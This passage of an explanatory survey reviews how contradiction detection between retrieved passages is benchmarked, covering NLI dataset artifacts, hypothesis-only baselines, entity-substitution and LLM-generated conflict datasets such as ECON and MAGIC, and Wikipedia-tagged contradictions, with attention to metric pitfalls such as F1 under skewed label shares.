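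Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, were nearly always right when the correct answer was entailment. When it wasn't, most scored below 10%, although random guessing would score 50%. BERT was wrong on every pair in which the subject and object were swapped, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

A model trained on MultiNLI can learn to predict entailment whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second. Among the training pairs that fit this description, 2,158 are entailments and 261 are not, so this shortcut is right 89% of the time. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, only the first sentence contains a negation, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle those with another shortcut, treating negation as contradiction.

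HANS tests contradiction only indirectly, because it labels pairs as entailment or non-entailment. McCoy and colleagues chose these labels because they often found it unclear whether a pair was contradictory or neutral. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, though the wording suggests otherwise. A model that relies on word overlap would probably label "Santer succeeded Delors" and "Delors succeeded Santer" as entailment and miss the contradiction, but HANS doesn't measure how often that happens.

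Adding 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data fixed most of the errors, but the improvement didn't always extend to sentence types missing from those examples. When the researchers left out the passive sentences that entail their active versions, BERT scored 0% on them. The added data still contained many passives labelled as non-entailment, so BERT had probably learned to give every passive that label. A current language model would very likely handle simple swaps like these, but any model trained on labelled pairs can pick up similar rules from uneven data.

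### One text hidden

Contradiction is a relation between two texts, so detecting it should require reading both. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on only the second sentence of each NLI pair, the hypothesis.

| Test set | Always choosing the most common label | Hypothesis alone |
|---|---|---|
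| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, same genres as the training data | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% |

The clues come from how crowd workers write. Given a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". Adding a negation is a quick way to make a sentence false, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of contradiction. So did "sleeping", which rules out almost any other activity, and "cat", probably because many of the photographs showed dogs.

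To find these words, the researchers used pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label)) ]

The value is zero if the word is no more common under that label than elsewhere, and positive if it is more common. A word can have a high value and still be infrequent. None of the five words most closely tied to contradiction in MultiNLI appeared in more than 7.6% of the contradictory hypotheses. A keyword filter based on any one of them would therefore miss most contradictions even in this data, and the classifier must have combined many small clues.

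Full NLI models benefited from the clues too. The best of the three that Gururangan and colleagues tested correctly labeled 93.4% of the SNLI pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly, and 72.7% of the rest. Since 72.7% is far above chance, the model did use both sentences. But its overall score of 86.5% overstated how well it compared them.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) counted the evidence against the shortcut of treating negation as contradiction in a MultiNLI training set, and found that only 1,521 of 206,175 pairs (0.7%) were entailments with one of four negation words. Standard models tended to do worst on neutral pairs that contained such a word. Search results can easily include such neutral pairs. For example, one passage might give the opening date of the Harwick Bridge, and another might say "No lorries may cross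 the Harwick Bridge". Nobody wrote the second passage to contradict the first, so "no" is a much weaker clue than in the training data, and a model that relies on it will raise false alarms.

Later datasets have the same problem to varying degrees. In *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021), a hypothesis-only classifier for clinical text did best on contradictions, with 73.2% precision and 72.8% recall. *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, contains pairs written by lay people and pairs written by experts. In the lay pairs, the three words most closely tied to contradiction were all negations, but in the expert pairs only one of the top three was a negation. More careful writing seems to weaken this clue but not remove it.

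### Same name, different person

*AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) keeps the name fixed and changes the person, place or thing it refers to. The researchers started from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that share a name, and picked passages on similar topics by looking for shared runs of four to nine words. A language model then wrote 36,098 questions that the passages answer differently.

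One test question is when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930. The passages about the two men don't contradict each other, but entity matching on the surname would flag them as conflicting. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, wrote that one Senator Grundy had served in both periods.

A complete answer had to give every person's full name with the right fact. GPT-4 managed this for about 38% of questions, and for 58% after seeing two worked examples. Without worked examples, no model scored above 0.5 on a measure of how well answers paired names with facts. But when the prompt contained only one relevant passage, all of them scored between 0.7 and 0.8. The models found the facts fairly easily but had more trouble keeping the passages separate.

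AmbigDocs tests a model's answers, not whether it detects conflicts. A model that merges two senators in an answer might also label their dates as conflicting, but Lee and colleagues didn't test this. Wang and colleagues ran their conflict detector on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a related collection of ambiguous questions, and it reported conflicts for about 68% of them. They treat this collection as naturally occurring conflict, but an ambiguous question can have a different correct answer for each reading, so some of the reported conflicts may be between passages that are all correct.

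Newer models still have difficulty with shared names. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B scored 52.7% on AmbigDocs using a method designed for conflicting documents. This is hard to compare with GPT-4's 58% because the set-up was different. The same model and method scored 26.4% on RAMDocs, a harder successor that adds misinformation and irrelevant documents.

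Document order in RAMDocs is a clue to which documents are correct. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that the released version lists a correct document first for 476 of its 500 questions and puts irrelevant documents mostly at the end. A model that favours the first document would have an advantage unless the tester shuffled them.

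### Why embedding similarity is not a conflict score

PAWS provides an extreme case of the problem with cosine similarity. An embedding that only counts words gives two sentences with the same words the same vector, so their cosine is exactly 1. The sentences that swap the ship's ports would then look more alike than most paraphrases. A classifier that applied a cosine threshold to such vectors scored 29.0% on the Quora part of PAWS, and 30.0% after training on PAWS pairs.

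Current embedding models take word order into account, but they still tend to place contradictory sentences close together. Low similarity doesn't indicate conflict either, because the least similar passages are unrelated. Similarity is useful for choosing which passages to compare. Some researchers have also trained embeddings specifically to retrieve contradictions.

In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote a paraphrase, a contradiction and an unrelated sentence for each of 5,000 facts from Wikidata. They embedded the sentences and plotted the vectors along the three directions in which they varied most. With a small embedding model, the three kinds of sentence overlapped in one cluster. With a larger model, they began to form two groups with a blurred boundary.

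The vectors may still contain the relevant information even though the plots don't show it. The three kinds separated clearly when the researchers trained a single linear projection onto two dimensions. But they had made the contradictions by negating the relation, so the projection may have learned partly to recognise negation, much as the hypothesis-only classifier did.

### Scoring topic and agreement separately

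The same paper introduces TCR, short for Transparent Conflict Resolution, which uses two encoders to score topic and factual agreement separately. For a statement s, let p be a paraphrase, c a conflicting statement and u an unrelated one. Write e(x) = exp(sim(s, x)/τ), where sim is the similarity of two vectors and τ controls how strongly differences count. The encoders are built around these ratios:

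topic: [e(p) + e(c)] / [e(p) + e(c) + e(u)]

agreement: e(p) / [e(p) + e(c) + e(u)]

Raising the topic ratio pulls paraphrases and contradictions towards the statement and pushes unrelated sentences away. Raising the agreement ratio pulls only the paraphrases closer. (The paper calls these ratios losses, but training normally minimises losses, so it presumably means their negative logarithms.) A contradiction should then have a high topic score and a low agreement score. The plotted thresholds are above 0.65 for topic and below 0.40 for agreement.

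Scoring topic and agreement separately avoids the geometric problem with a single cosine. If two sentences agree and both contradict a third, all three can be close in the topic space, while only the two that agree are close in the agreement space.

Ye and colleagues built TCR for context-memory conflicts, not for conflicts between passages. In use, both encoders compare the user's question with the passage, and a third score estimates whether the model can answer the question from memory. It is unclear what it means for a passage to agree factually with a question, since "When did the Harwick Bridge open?" fits a passage that says 1932 as well as one that says 1934. On the team's own Wikidata test, TCR had an F1 of 84.3%, compared with 71.2% for prompting Llama 3 8B. The encoders could compare two passages instead, but these results don't show how well that would work.

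### How a test can give away its answers

Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, study whether retrieved passages contain enough information to answer a question. Finding conflicts is a different task, but in both cases test builders need contrasting examples that differ only in the property they want to test.

They measured the share of pairs in which a method scores the sufficient evidence above the insufficient evidence, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5. They checked for leaks by scoring clues that can't establish whether the evidence is sufficient.

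| Test data | Clue | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, with unrelated questions as the unanswerable ones | Share of the question's words found in the passage | 0.993 |
| SQuAD 2.0, with unanswerable questions that people wrote about the passage | Share of the question's words found in the passage | 0.573 |
| HotpotQA, with a needed passage replaced | Lowest share of the question's words found in any passage, with rare words counting more | 0.941 |
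| IIRC | Number of passages | 0.891 |
| Wikipedia articles created after July 2026 | Wording of the question alone | 0.656 |

Word overlap nearly solves the SQuAD test when the unanswerable questions are unrelated to the passage, but is almost useless when people write those questions to fit the passage. A conflict test whose harmless pairs were all unrelated passages would have a similar flaw, because a detector could score well just by recognising a shared topic. In the HotpotQA test, the replacement passage typically covered 4.6% of the question's weighted words, compared with 44.8% for the original passage.

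RINSE, the researchers' own method, adds up three scores: how well the passages cover each part of the question, whether any passage seems to offer an answer, and a signal from inside a small language model that reads several passages together. It averaged 0.837 over six datasets, compared with 0.784 for GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026. The answer format may explain part of that gap, since GPT-6 Luna answered only yes or no and so tied on 26% to 57% of pairs. GPT-6 Luna scored higher than RINSE, 0.799 to 0.684, on the SQuAD questions that people wrote to fit the passage.

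On the HotpotQA pairs where the overlap clue was tied, RINSE's score fell from 0.853 to 0.776 and GPT-6 Luna's from 0.764 to 0.709. Both methods may have benefited from the clue, although the tied pairs could also be harder for other reasons. Adding the same 20 passages to both sides reduced the score of the clue alone from 0.941 to 0.510, but a classifier given the passages without the question still scored 0.743. Pairs matched on one feature can still differ on another. In NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news, the researchers selected 832 pairs with equal numbers of supporting articles on both sides, but in 831 the sufficient side had fewer passages overall.

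## Benchmarks of artificial conflicts

Contradictions are rare in most real text, and labelling them takes expert time. Researchers therefore often create their own by altering a passage or having a language model write one, so they already know the right label. Sami and colleagues, who work on policy documents, call planted contradictions the dominant way to evaluate detectors in their field. But the way the conflicts are made determines what they look like, so a detector can score well by detecting traces of that process.

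### Swapping one name for another

The simplest method is entity substitution, which *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) describes as the most popular way to test how question-answering systems handle conflicting knowledge. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) automated it in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*.

Their software starts with a question, its answer and a passage that contains the answer. It keeps only questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place, then replaces every mention of that answer in the passage. For a question about whom the US fought in the First World War, it replaces "Germany" with "Taiwan" in a passage about the US declaring war. The software can choose the replacement in four ways. The table gives an example of each for a passage about Saint Peter at the gates of heaven, with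 the share of replacements that human graders found grammatical.

| Replacement | Example | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Another name for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86% |
| Same type, taken from other answers in the dataset | Mary Quant | 84% |
| Same type, chosen by popularity on Wikipedia | John Wayne | 98% |
| Different type | the United Nations | 16% |

Besides grammatical errors, some altered passages contain details that make no sense in context. One has "Hodgson" playing the Yankees for a baseball championship, and another gives the number of American farmers as "1000 sq metres". A reader can tell that something is wrong with these passages without seeing the originals. A classifier could do the same, much as hypothesis-only classifiers label some SNLI pairs correctly without seeing the premise.

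Longpre and colleagues were studying context-memory conflicts, so they gave the model only the altered passage and checked whether it still answered "Germany". A contradiction between passages arises only when someone pairs the altered passage with the original. The version made from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, is now widely known as NQ-Swap, and researchers have reused it in trials with PDF files.

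A conflicting pair made by entity substitution differs only in a name, date or number, which is what entity matching detects. If the harmless pairs repeat the same answer, entity matching will score almost perfectly. But on Ritter and colleagues' web data, only 1.2% of such mismatches were contradictions. Entity substitution can't reveal this weakness because it produces no pairs like P1 and P2 from the Harwick example, where the years differ but the passages agree.

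Replacing a name with an alias would add some harmless mismatches, since Simon Peter and Saint Peter are the same person. Longpre and colleagues tried this on questions that T5, a Google model from 2019, had answered correctly from the original passage. With the alias, T5 gave an answer that matched neither name at least 15% of the time. In 40% of a sample of these cases, the answer was a variant of the original name that the strict scoring had rejected. In the others, the new name changed the model's answer even though the facts were the same.

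### Writing a passage for each answer

Cheng and colleagues wanted conflicts that were not simply edited copies. To build their dataset, ECON, they asked Llama 3 70B for three alternative answers to a question, which didn't have to be true. The model then wrote two short texts supporting each answer, in the style of web search results. Pairs of texts count as conflicting if they support different answers and non-conflicting if they support the same one. For a question about a zoo that opened in Dubai in 1967, one text names Desert Dreams Zoo and another names Dubai Safari Park.

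Three annotators checked 200 pairs, and their majority verdict matched the automatic label in 92% of cases. Most of the errors came from ambiguous questions. For example, if the question is who was president of the United States, with no date, texts naming different presidents can both be right.

These answer conflicts mostly involve names, dates and numbers because the source questions have short answers. The team's second procedure produces more varied conflicts. It starts from a list of facts behind a yes-or-no question, such as whether Plato could have agreed with the beliefs of Jainism. Llama 3 70B rewrites some of the facts to contradict the originals, then writes a paragraph of about 100 words from a chosen mix of original and altered facts. In one paragraph, Plato was born around 428 BC and believed in reincarnation, while in its counterpart he was born around 228 BC and rejected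 it.

The second procedure also provides a measure of how much two paragraphs conflict. Let pᵢ be a list of zeros and ones that marks which facts paragraph i has in altered form. With n facts in total, the intensity of conflict is

f(i, j) = sum(pᵢ ⊕ pⱼ) / n

where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two paragraphs uses the altered fact. If one paragraph keeps all four original facts and the other alters one, the intensity is 1/4. Two annotators rated the conflict in a sample of pairs, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with this measure. The formula gives every altered fact the same weight, which may explain some of the disagreement.

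### Sentences and paragraphs

ECON has short texts of about 26 words and long ones of about 78. The table shows F1 scores for answer conflicts. For NLI models, "highest" requires contradiction to be the most likely label, while "looser" only requires it to be more likely than entailment.

| Detector | Short texts | Long texts |
|---|---|---|
| NLI-xlarge, highest | 81.3% | 59.0% |
| NLI-xlarge, looser | 88.4% | 70.2% |
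| NLI-xxlarge, highest | 82.5% | 76.5% |
| NLI-xxlarge, looser | 88.8% | 90.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 83.6% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4 | 76.4% | 81.1% |

The smaller NLI model does much worse on paragraphs because its recall falls from 70% to 43% under the stricter rule. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training on single sentences causes this drop. The larger model doesn't have this problem under the looser rule, so paragraph length isn't a fixed limit for NLI models. The best setting depends on both the model and the rule, and testing only NLI-xlarge with its usual rule would have led to the wrong conclusion about the whole method.

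F1 also makes weak detectors look better than they are on this dataset. MiniCheck-D, one of the factual-consistency models, flagged almost every short pair. It had 99.0% recall and 67.2% precision, so about two thirds of the pairs really conflict. A program that flagged every pair would therefore have an F1 of 2 × 0.67 × 1 / (0.67 + 1), or about 80%. GPT-4's F1 on short texts is lower, although its precision is 92% and its verdicts are far more useful.

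The scores for language models also depend on the prompt. Across three wordings of the question, precision hardly changed, but recall had a standard deviation of up to 5.6 percentage points. Adding the NLI model's prediction to the prompt helped weak models most. On long texts, it raised Llama 3 8B's recall from 47% to 73% and lowered its precision by only two points. Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B gained little or got slightly worse.

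### Near-copies are easier for most detectors

Cheng and colleagues also had the model imitate someone planting misinformation by editing a passage as little as possible so that it supported a different answer. For example, one text reported that Samantha Fox won *Britain's Next Top Model* in 2016, and the edited version changes only the winner's name, to Chloe Keenan. This is close to entity substitution, so comparing these pairs with separately written ones shows how much the method of creating conflicts affects the scores. All figures are the share of real conflicts that were detected.

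| Detector | Written separately | Edited copy and its original |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 74.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 | 68.5% | 79.6% |
| NLI-xlarge, highest | 56.4% | 72.7% |
| NLI-xxlarge, highest | 67.2% | 81.9% |
| NLI-xxlarge, looser | 90.4% | 88.1% |
| AlignScore-large | 84.4% | 63.1% |

GPT-4 missed 32% of the conflicts between separately written texts but only 20% of those between near-copies. When the researchers compared the edited text with a different text supporting the original answer, GPT-4's score fell back to 71.9%. So the shared wording must be what helps, presumably because it leaves only one difference to consider. A benchmark made by entity substitution will overstate how well a detector like GPT-4 handles passages by different authors. It will understate how well AlignScore does, so it can even rank detectors wrongly.

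Conflicts between near-copies aren't always easy to detect, though. They made up most of the conflicts that Zahweh and colleagues' judge missed, but it was comparing passages of up to 1,000 characters without a question indicating which detail mattered.

### One conflicting claim among several

Real passages often agree on most points and differ on one. Cheng and colleagues tested such partial conflicts with pairs of four-fact paragraphs in which one, two or three facts conflict.

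| Detector | One conflict | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 98.0% | 97.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 73.3% | 96.6% | 99.0% |
| NLI-xxlarge, looser | 71.9% | 94.5% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.8% | 85.6% | 93.1% |
| NLI-xlarge, highest | 21.1% | 48.0% | 65.7% |
| AlignScore-large | 27.6% | 69.9% | 90.2% |

Much of the rise comes from having more chances to notice a conflict. If GPT-4 had an independent 70.6% chance of spotting each conflict, it would catch at least one in 1 − 0.294² = 91% of pairs with two conflicts and in 97% of pairs with three. Its actual scores are similar or slightly higher. The first column is therefore the best guide to how reliably a detector notices a particular contradiction, and it is also the closest to ordinary retrieval.

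Another test kept one conflict and varied the number of matching facts from one to three. GPT-4 stayed between 69% and 71%, so the extra matching facts had little effect on it. AlignScore-large fell from 91% to 35%.

### Did the filter favour the detectors?

Llama 3 70B generated the texts and was also one of the detectors. A more serious problem is that ECON filtered the data with NLI-xxlarge, the NLI model that later scored highest. ECON kept a text only if NLI-xxlarge classified it as supporting the intended answer, so the filter may have removed pairs that the model would have misclassified in the test.

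Cheng and colleagues answered with two further experiments. In the first, they filtered the data with NLI-xlarge instead, and the larger model's F1 under the looser rule went from 88.8% to 89.6% on short texts and from 90.9% to 90.6% on long ones. With the smaller model as the filter, its own F1 on long texts rose from 70.2% to 74.5% under the looser rule but fell from 59.0% to 57.2% under the stricter one. The second experiment replaced the generator with Claude 3 Sonnet. Both Claude and Llama 3 70B then did better on short texts and worse on long ones, so neither had a particular advantage on its own writing.

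They also examined 100 rejected texts. Of these, 45 lacked information needed for the answer, 31 supported a different answer instead of the false one, and the rest were irrelevant. Any sensible filter would have removed most of these texts.

These results make it unlikely that any one model had a large advantage that the others lacked. They don't rule out an advantage for NLI models as a group, because both filters belong to the DeBERTa family and similar texts are probably difficult for both. Testing that would require a version filtered only by people. The experiments also cover only answer conflicts. The filter was even stricter for conflicts built from lists of facts, because the NLI model had to classify a paragraph as contradicting the opposite version of every fact.

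### Sets of documents

Gokul and colleagues built sets of documents instead of pairs, to match what a RAG system receives. They used Claude 3 Sonnet to add three kinds of contradiction to documents from HotpotQA. For a contradiction within one document, the model picked a sentence, wrote its opposite, continued that into a paragraph and appended it to the document. For a contradiction between two documents, the new paragraph became a separate document. For a contradiction among three, the model wrote three new documents on the topic of an existing one, with instructions that the third should make the first two incompatible.

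| Contradiction | Sets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 37.5% |
| Within one document | 491 | 26.3% |
| Between two | 356 | 19.1% |
| Among three | 320 | 17.1% |

The best F1 for deciding whether a set contained a contradiction was 0.710, from Claude 3 Sonnet with step-by-step reasoning. A program that always answered "yes" would have beaten it:

precision = 1,167 / 1,867 = 0.625

recall = 1,167 / 1,167 = 1

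F1 = 2 × 0.625 × 1 / (0.625 + 1) = 0.769

A program that always answers "yes" would still be useless, because it would raise a false alarm on all 700 harmless sets. Claude's precision and recall imply about 34 false alarms. F1 doesn't count the harmless sets that a detector correctly leaves alone, so constant flagging scores well when conflicts are common. Accuracy is a fairer comparison here. Claude reached 71.0%, against 62.5% for always answering "yes". Of the eight combinations of model and prompt, the only other one to beat 62.5% was Llama 3.3 70B without step-by-step reasoning, at 67.9%.

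Naming the type of contradiction was harder. The best accuracy was 40.1%, whereas always choosing "within one document" would have scored 42%.

Contradictions between two documents were the easiest to detect. Llama 3.3 70B found 89% of them but only 33% of those within a single document. The wording may have made them easier to find. One original document describes Apple Remote Desktop as a Macintosh application, and the new document begins with the claim that it "is not a Macintosh application", which keyword matching would also catch. But negation can't explain the gap between the two types, because Claude wrote the contradictory sentences in the same way for both. Perhaps the models mainly compare documents with each other and do less to check whether each one is consistent.

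A more basic problem with the three-document examples is that some may not contain a contradiction. Two expert annotators looked at 140 examples, all of which were supposed to contain one. They recognised 84 of the 100 that involved one or two documents, but only 17 of the 40 that involved three. Gokul and colleagues conclude that the contradictions are subtle. They rechecked the 16 missed cases with one or two documents and judged them all to be contradictory, but they report no such check for the 23 missed cases with three.

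Some of those 23 may not be contradictions. In one of the paper's examples, the first two documents are identical and describe David C as a passionate artist. The third says that he devotes all his time to a single pursuit, but no third document could make two identical texts contradict each other. The researchers acknowledge that they had no automatic quality control. If the annotators' share held for all 320 sets, about 184 would contain no recognisable contradiction, and a model would lose marks for correctly answering "no" to them.

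### Conflicts built from a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, so it can produce contradictions that take several steps to see. *MAGIC* (Lee, Lee and Kim, 2025) uses one based on Wikidata. Software picks a triple and collects the facts connected to it, up to 15 in all. OpenAI's o3-mini then writes one or more triples that conflict with the original, GPT-4o-mini turns both sets of triples into passages, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet checks that the passages contain the intended facts. Finally, two researchers remove trivial or incoherent conflicts by hand.

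In a single-hop conflict, one fact directly contradicts another, while a multi-hop conflict requires the reader to connect several facts. For example, one set of facts is that the municipality of Novo Jardim is in the Brazilian state of Tocantins. The other is that Tocantins borders Mato Grosso and that Mato Grosso contains Novo Jardim. To see the contradiction, the reader also has to know that neighbouring states don't share territory.

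MAGIC has 1,080 pairs of passages with one to four conflicts each. Lee and colleagues asked five models, all from 2023 or 2024, to report the conflicts and quote the sentences involved. A pair counts as "located" only if the model found every conflict in it. The average scores follow.

| Conflicts in the pair | Single-hop, detected | Single-hop, located | Multi-hop, detected | Multi-hop, located |
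|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.9% | 63.0% | 46.1% | 32.7% |
| 2 | 76.3% | 48.6% | 59.4% | 29.1% |
| 3 | 85.9% | 48.2% | 65.9% | 25.3% |
| 4 | 87.6% | 42.2% | 69.2% | 15.3% |

When a pair contains more conflicts, a model is more likely to notice that something is wrong but less likely to find every conflict. Much of the decline in the second measure comes from requiring the model to find them all. If a model located each single-hop conflict 63% of the time, independently of the others, it would find both of two conflicts 40% of the time and all of four only 16% of the time. The actual scores are higher, at 48.6% and 42.2%, so individual conflicts don't seem to get harder to locate as their number grows.

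The drop from single-hop to multi-hop is more informative, because it appears even with one conflict. GPT-4o-mini fell from 86% to 71% on detection, and the reasoning model o1 fell from 87% to 36%. Lee and colleagues describe o1 as cautious, because it often answered "no conflict" in ambiguous cases. One of their examples has the form "A consists of B" against "A has C, and B is not part of C". On a strict reading these are compatible, since B could be a part of A outside C. Some of o1's errors may be disagreements over what counts as a contradiction. In a small pilot, though, three people who each read 20 examples detected 92.5% of the conflicts on average, so most of the labels are probably correct.

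Every pair in MAGIC contains a conflict, so the detection score measures only recall, and a program that always reported a conflict would score 100%. A detailed prompt asking the model to list each conflict raised detection scores by as much as 39% over a plain yes-or-no question. The detailed prompt may also cause more false alarms, as happened when Sami and colleagues asked models to list every contradiction in a policy, but MAGIC can't be used to check this because it has no pairs without conflicts.

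### Contracts and company policies

In *ContraGen*, Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025) generated business documents and planted six types of contradiction in them, including conflicts over dates, procedures and who has authority. *LegalWiz*, the source of the NLI and LLM-judge comparison for legal documents, is a later version of the same work.

The prompts produce unusually clean contradictions because they require the model to contradict a chosen sentence directly and forbid words such as "however", "may" and "sometimes". Real policies use these words to introduce exceptions, which often explain why two rules that seem to conflict are compatible. Even so, people reviewing the ContraGen documents noticed the contradictions in only 54% of cases.

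In the legal version, a hybrid of an NLI model and GPT-4o had an F1 of 89.5% for contradictions within a document and 70.9% for those between documents. Gokul and colleagues instead found contradictions within a document harder to detect. This may be because the hybrid compared selected pairs of sentences, whereas Gokul and colleagues gave each model a whole set of documents and asked a single question.

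A planted sentence that allows a vendor to disclose confidential information to third parties as soon as an agreement ends shows why comparisons between documents are harder. The hybrid missed the sentence's conflict with a clause requiring the vendor to return or destroy confidential documents on termination, and wrongly flagged a conflict with a general warning that breaches lead to legal action. Both comparisons involve the same vendor and much of the same vocabulary, so a detector has to work out what each clause permits and when.

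Mantravadi and colleagues had people label every pair that any detector returned, and added the planted contradictions by hand. This caught some accidental conflicts that the generator had created while rewriting a document. But an accidental conflict that no detector returned would be missing from the labels, so true recall could be lower than reported.

The same question about filters applies to *ContraVis* (2026), a tool for reviewing contracts. GPT-4.1 writes contradictions into a contract, and an NLI model scores how strongly each one contradicts the sentence it targets. Experts review only the contradictions that pass, so they can't restore any that the NLI model rejected. The remaining contradictions would probably be easier than average for a detector based on a similar model.

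### Known labels and unknown frequency

Artificial conflicts let researchers vary one property at a time. Gokul and colleagues generated contradictory paragraphs of different lengths and found that Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 62% to 53% as the length rose from under 50 words to over 150. Collected examples rarely allow this kind of comparison, because longer passages usually differ in topic and style too. When the generation works, researchers also know exactly which claims conflict, so they can score a detector on whether it finds the right sentences.

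A benchmark's designer chooses its share of conflicts, which is about two thirds in ECON, 62.5% in Gokul and colleagues' sets and 100% in MAGIC. On ECON's long texts, NLI-xxlarge had a precision of 93.1% and a recall of 88.8% under the looser rule, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless pairs. At that rate, its precision would be about 43% if one pair in ten conflicted, and 6% if one in a hundred did. These figures are only illustrations, because harmless pairs from a search would differ from those in ECON.

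The wording of the two texts isn't independent either. In ECON, one model writes both texts for the same question. In MAGIC, both passages come from nearly the same list of facts, so both passages in a pair about Moscow mention the same districts and the same twin city. The claims therefore line up almost one to one, and the detector has little work to do in finding which claims to compare. Two real authors may use different names, leave out the date or describe different stages of one event.

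Sami and colleagues offer some evidence that success on planted contradictions carries over to genuine ones. While testing their system, they found five genuine contradictions in the original policies, three in one collection and two in another. But nobody had searched those policies exhaustively by hand, so the number the system missed is unknown.

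## Conflicts found by people in real sources

Researchers can also collect existing passages and have people decide whether they conflict, instead of planting contradictions. These passages may use different terms, count different things or require some arithmetic to compare. The labels are less certain than for planted contradictions, and the datasets are small because each case takes a person a long time to check.

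### Contradictions that Wikipedia editors tagged

Wikipedia editors mark problems with maintenance tags, three of which are for contradictions within an article or between articles. For *WikiContradict* (2024), Hou, Pascale and colleagues collected about 1,200 articles with these tags in February 2024. They examined 261 tags, reading the article, the editor's comment and, where necessary, the edit history and talk page. They accepted only 130, about half, as contradictions.

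For each accepted tag, they copied out the two conflicting passages and wrote at least one question that the passages answer differently. This took about 30 minutes per tag and produced 253 cases. In 161, the contradiction is explicit. For example, one passage says that three monks know the recipe for Chartreuse, and the other says that two do. The remaining 92 are implicit, meaning that the reader has to infer something to see the contradiction.

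One implicit case concerns the sinking of the *Lusitania*. The first passage gives 761 survivors out of 1,266 passengers and 696 crew. The second says that 1,195 of the 1,959 people aboard were killed. It gives no number of survivors, so the reader has to subtract:

1,959 − 1,195 = 764

The passages therefore disagree by three survivors. A rule that flags any difference between numbers would report a conflict here, but only because it compares survivors with deaths. It would also report one if the second passage gave 1,198 deaths, even though both passages would then imply 761 survivors. A rule that compares only figures for the same quantity would miss the conflict, because it would find no second figure for survivors. The passages also disagree about how many people were aboard, which the first passage's figures put at 1,266 + 696 = 1,962, and about how many died, which the same figures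 imply was 1,962 − 761 = 1,201.

Hou and colleagues edited some passages to make sense on their own, for example by replacing "The larvae" with "The larvae of Antherina". This removes the unclear references that chunking often creates, so the passages are somewhat easier to compare than raw search results.

How reliable the labels are is harder to judge. Researchers usually measure agreement between two labellers with Cohen's kappa:

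κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Hou and colleagues report kappas of 0.58 to 0.88 for the grading of models' answers, but none for whether the passages contradict each other. When they studied 55 cases closely for the grading, they dropped 7 because the inconsistency wasn't clear enough. If the same share of the other 205 cases were unclear, the dataset would contain about 26 doubtful contradictions.

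Editors add these tags so that someone will fix the contradictions, and some have probably disappeared from Wikipedia since 2024. The stored passages still conflict, but a system that searches today's Wikipedia may find only the corrected text. The set also contains only contradictions that an editor had noticed, whereas Semnani and colleagues looked for unknown ones to build WikiCollide.

### Recognising agreement as well as conflict

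Like MAGIC, WikiContradict contains only conflicts, so it can be used to measure a detector's recall but not how often the detector raises false alarms. One LLM judge reached 67.4% recall on it in 2026.

In a smaller test, Hou and colleagues took 48 cases and revised the passages by hand until both gave the same answer to the question. They then asked five models whether each pair of passages, original and revised, contained conflicting information that could lead to different answers. The last column is the average of the other two.

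| Model | Conflicts recognised | Revised pairs cleared | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89.6% | 43.8% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 77.1% | 47.9% | 62.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 76.6% | 12.8% | 44.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.4% | 66.7% | 51.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.2% | 83.3% | 43.8% |

Llama 2 70B's recall was nearly as high as Llama 3 70B's, but its results on the revised pairs show that it reported conflicts almost regardless of the text. GPT-4 recognised most contradictions but judged fewer than half of the revised pairs to be free of conflict, and it made up reasons why the others conflicted. If it wrongly flagged 56% of non-conflicting pairs in practice and one pair in ten conflicted, its precision would be about 15%.

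That estimate is probably too pessimistic for ordinary search results. The revised pairs are unusually hard because the researchers started with contradictory passages and resolved only the conflict relevant to the question. For example, correcting the number of *Lusitania* survivors could still leave two different totals for people aboard. Only one person graded each response, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. Even so, researchers could miss the same weakness in a newer model if they tested it only on contradictions.

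Implicit conflicts were harder to recognise than explicit ones. GPT-4 recognised 97% of explicit conflicts and 76% of implicit ones, while Llama 3 70B recognised 93% and 47%.

A model can also recognise a conflict without mentioning it in an answer. When Hou and colleagues gave models both passages and asked the question, no model presented both sides as contradictory in more than 10.4% of its answers. Telling the models to reflect any contradictory information raised that share from 10.4% to 43.8% for Llama 3 70B, but only from 6.3% to 10.4% for GPT-4. GPT-4 recognised nearly 90% of the same conflicts when asked about them directly.

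### How often ordinary questions retrieve different answers

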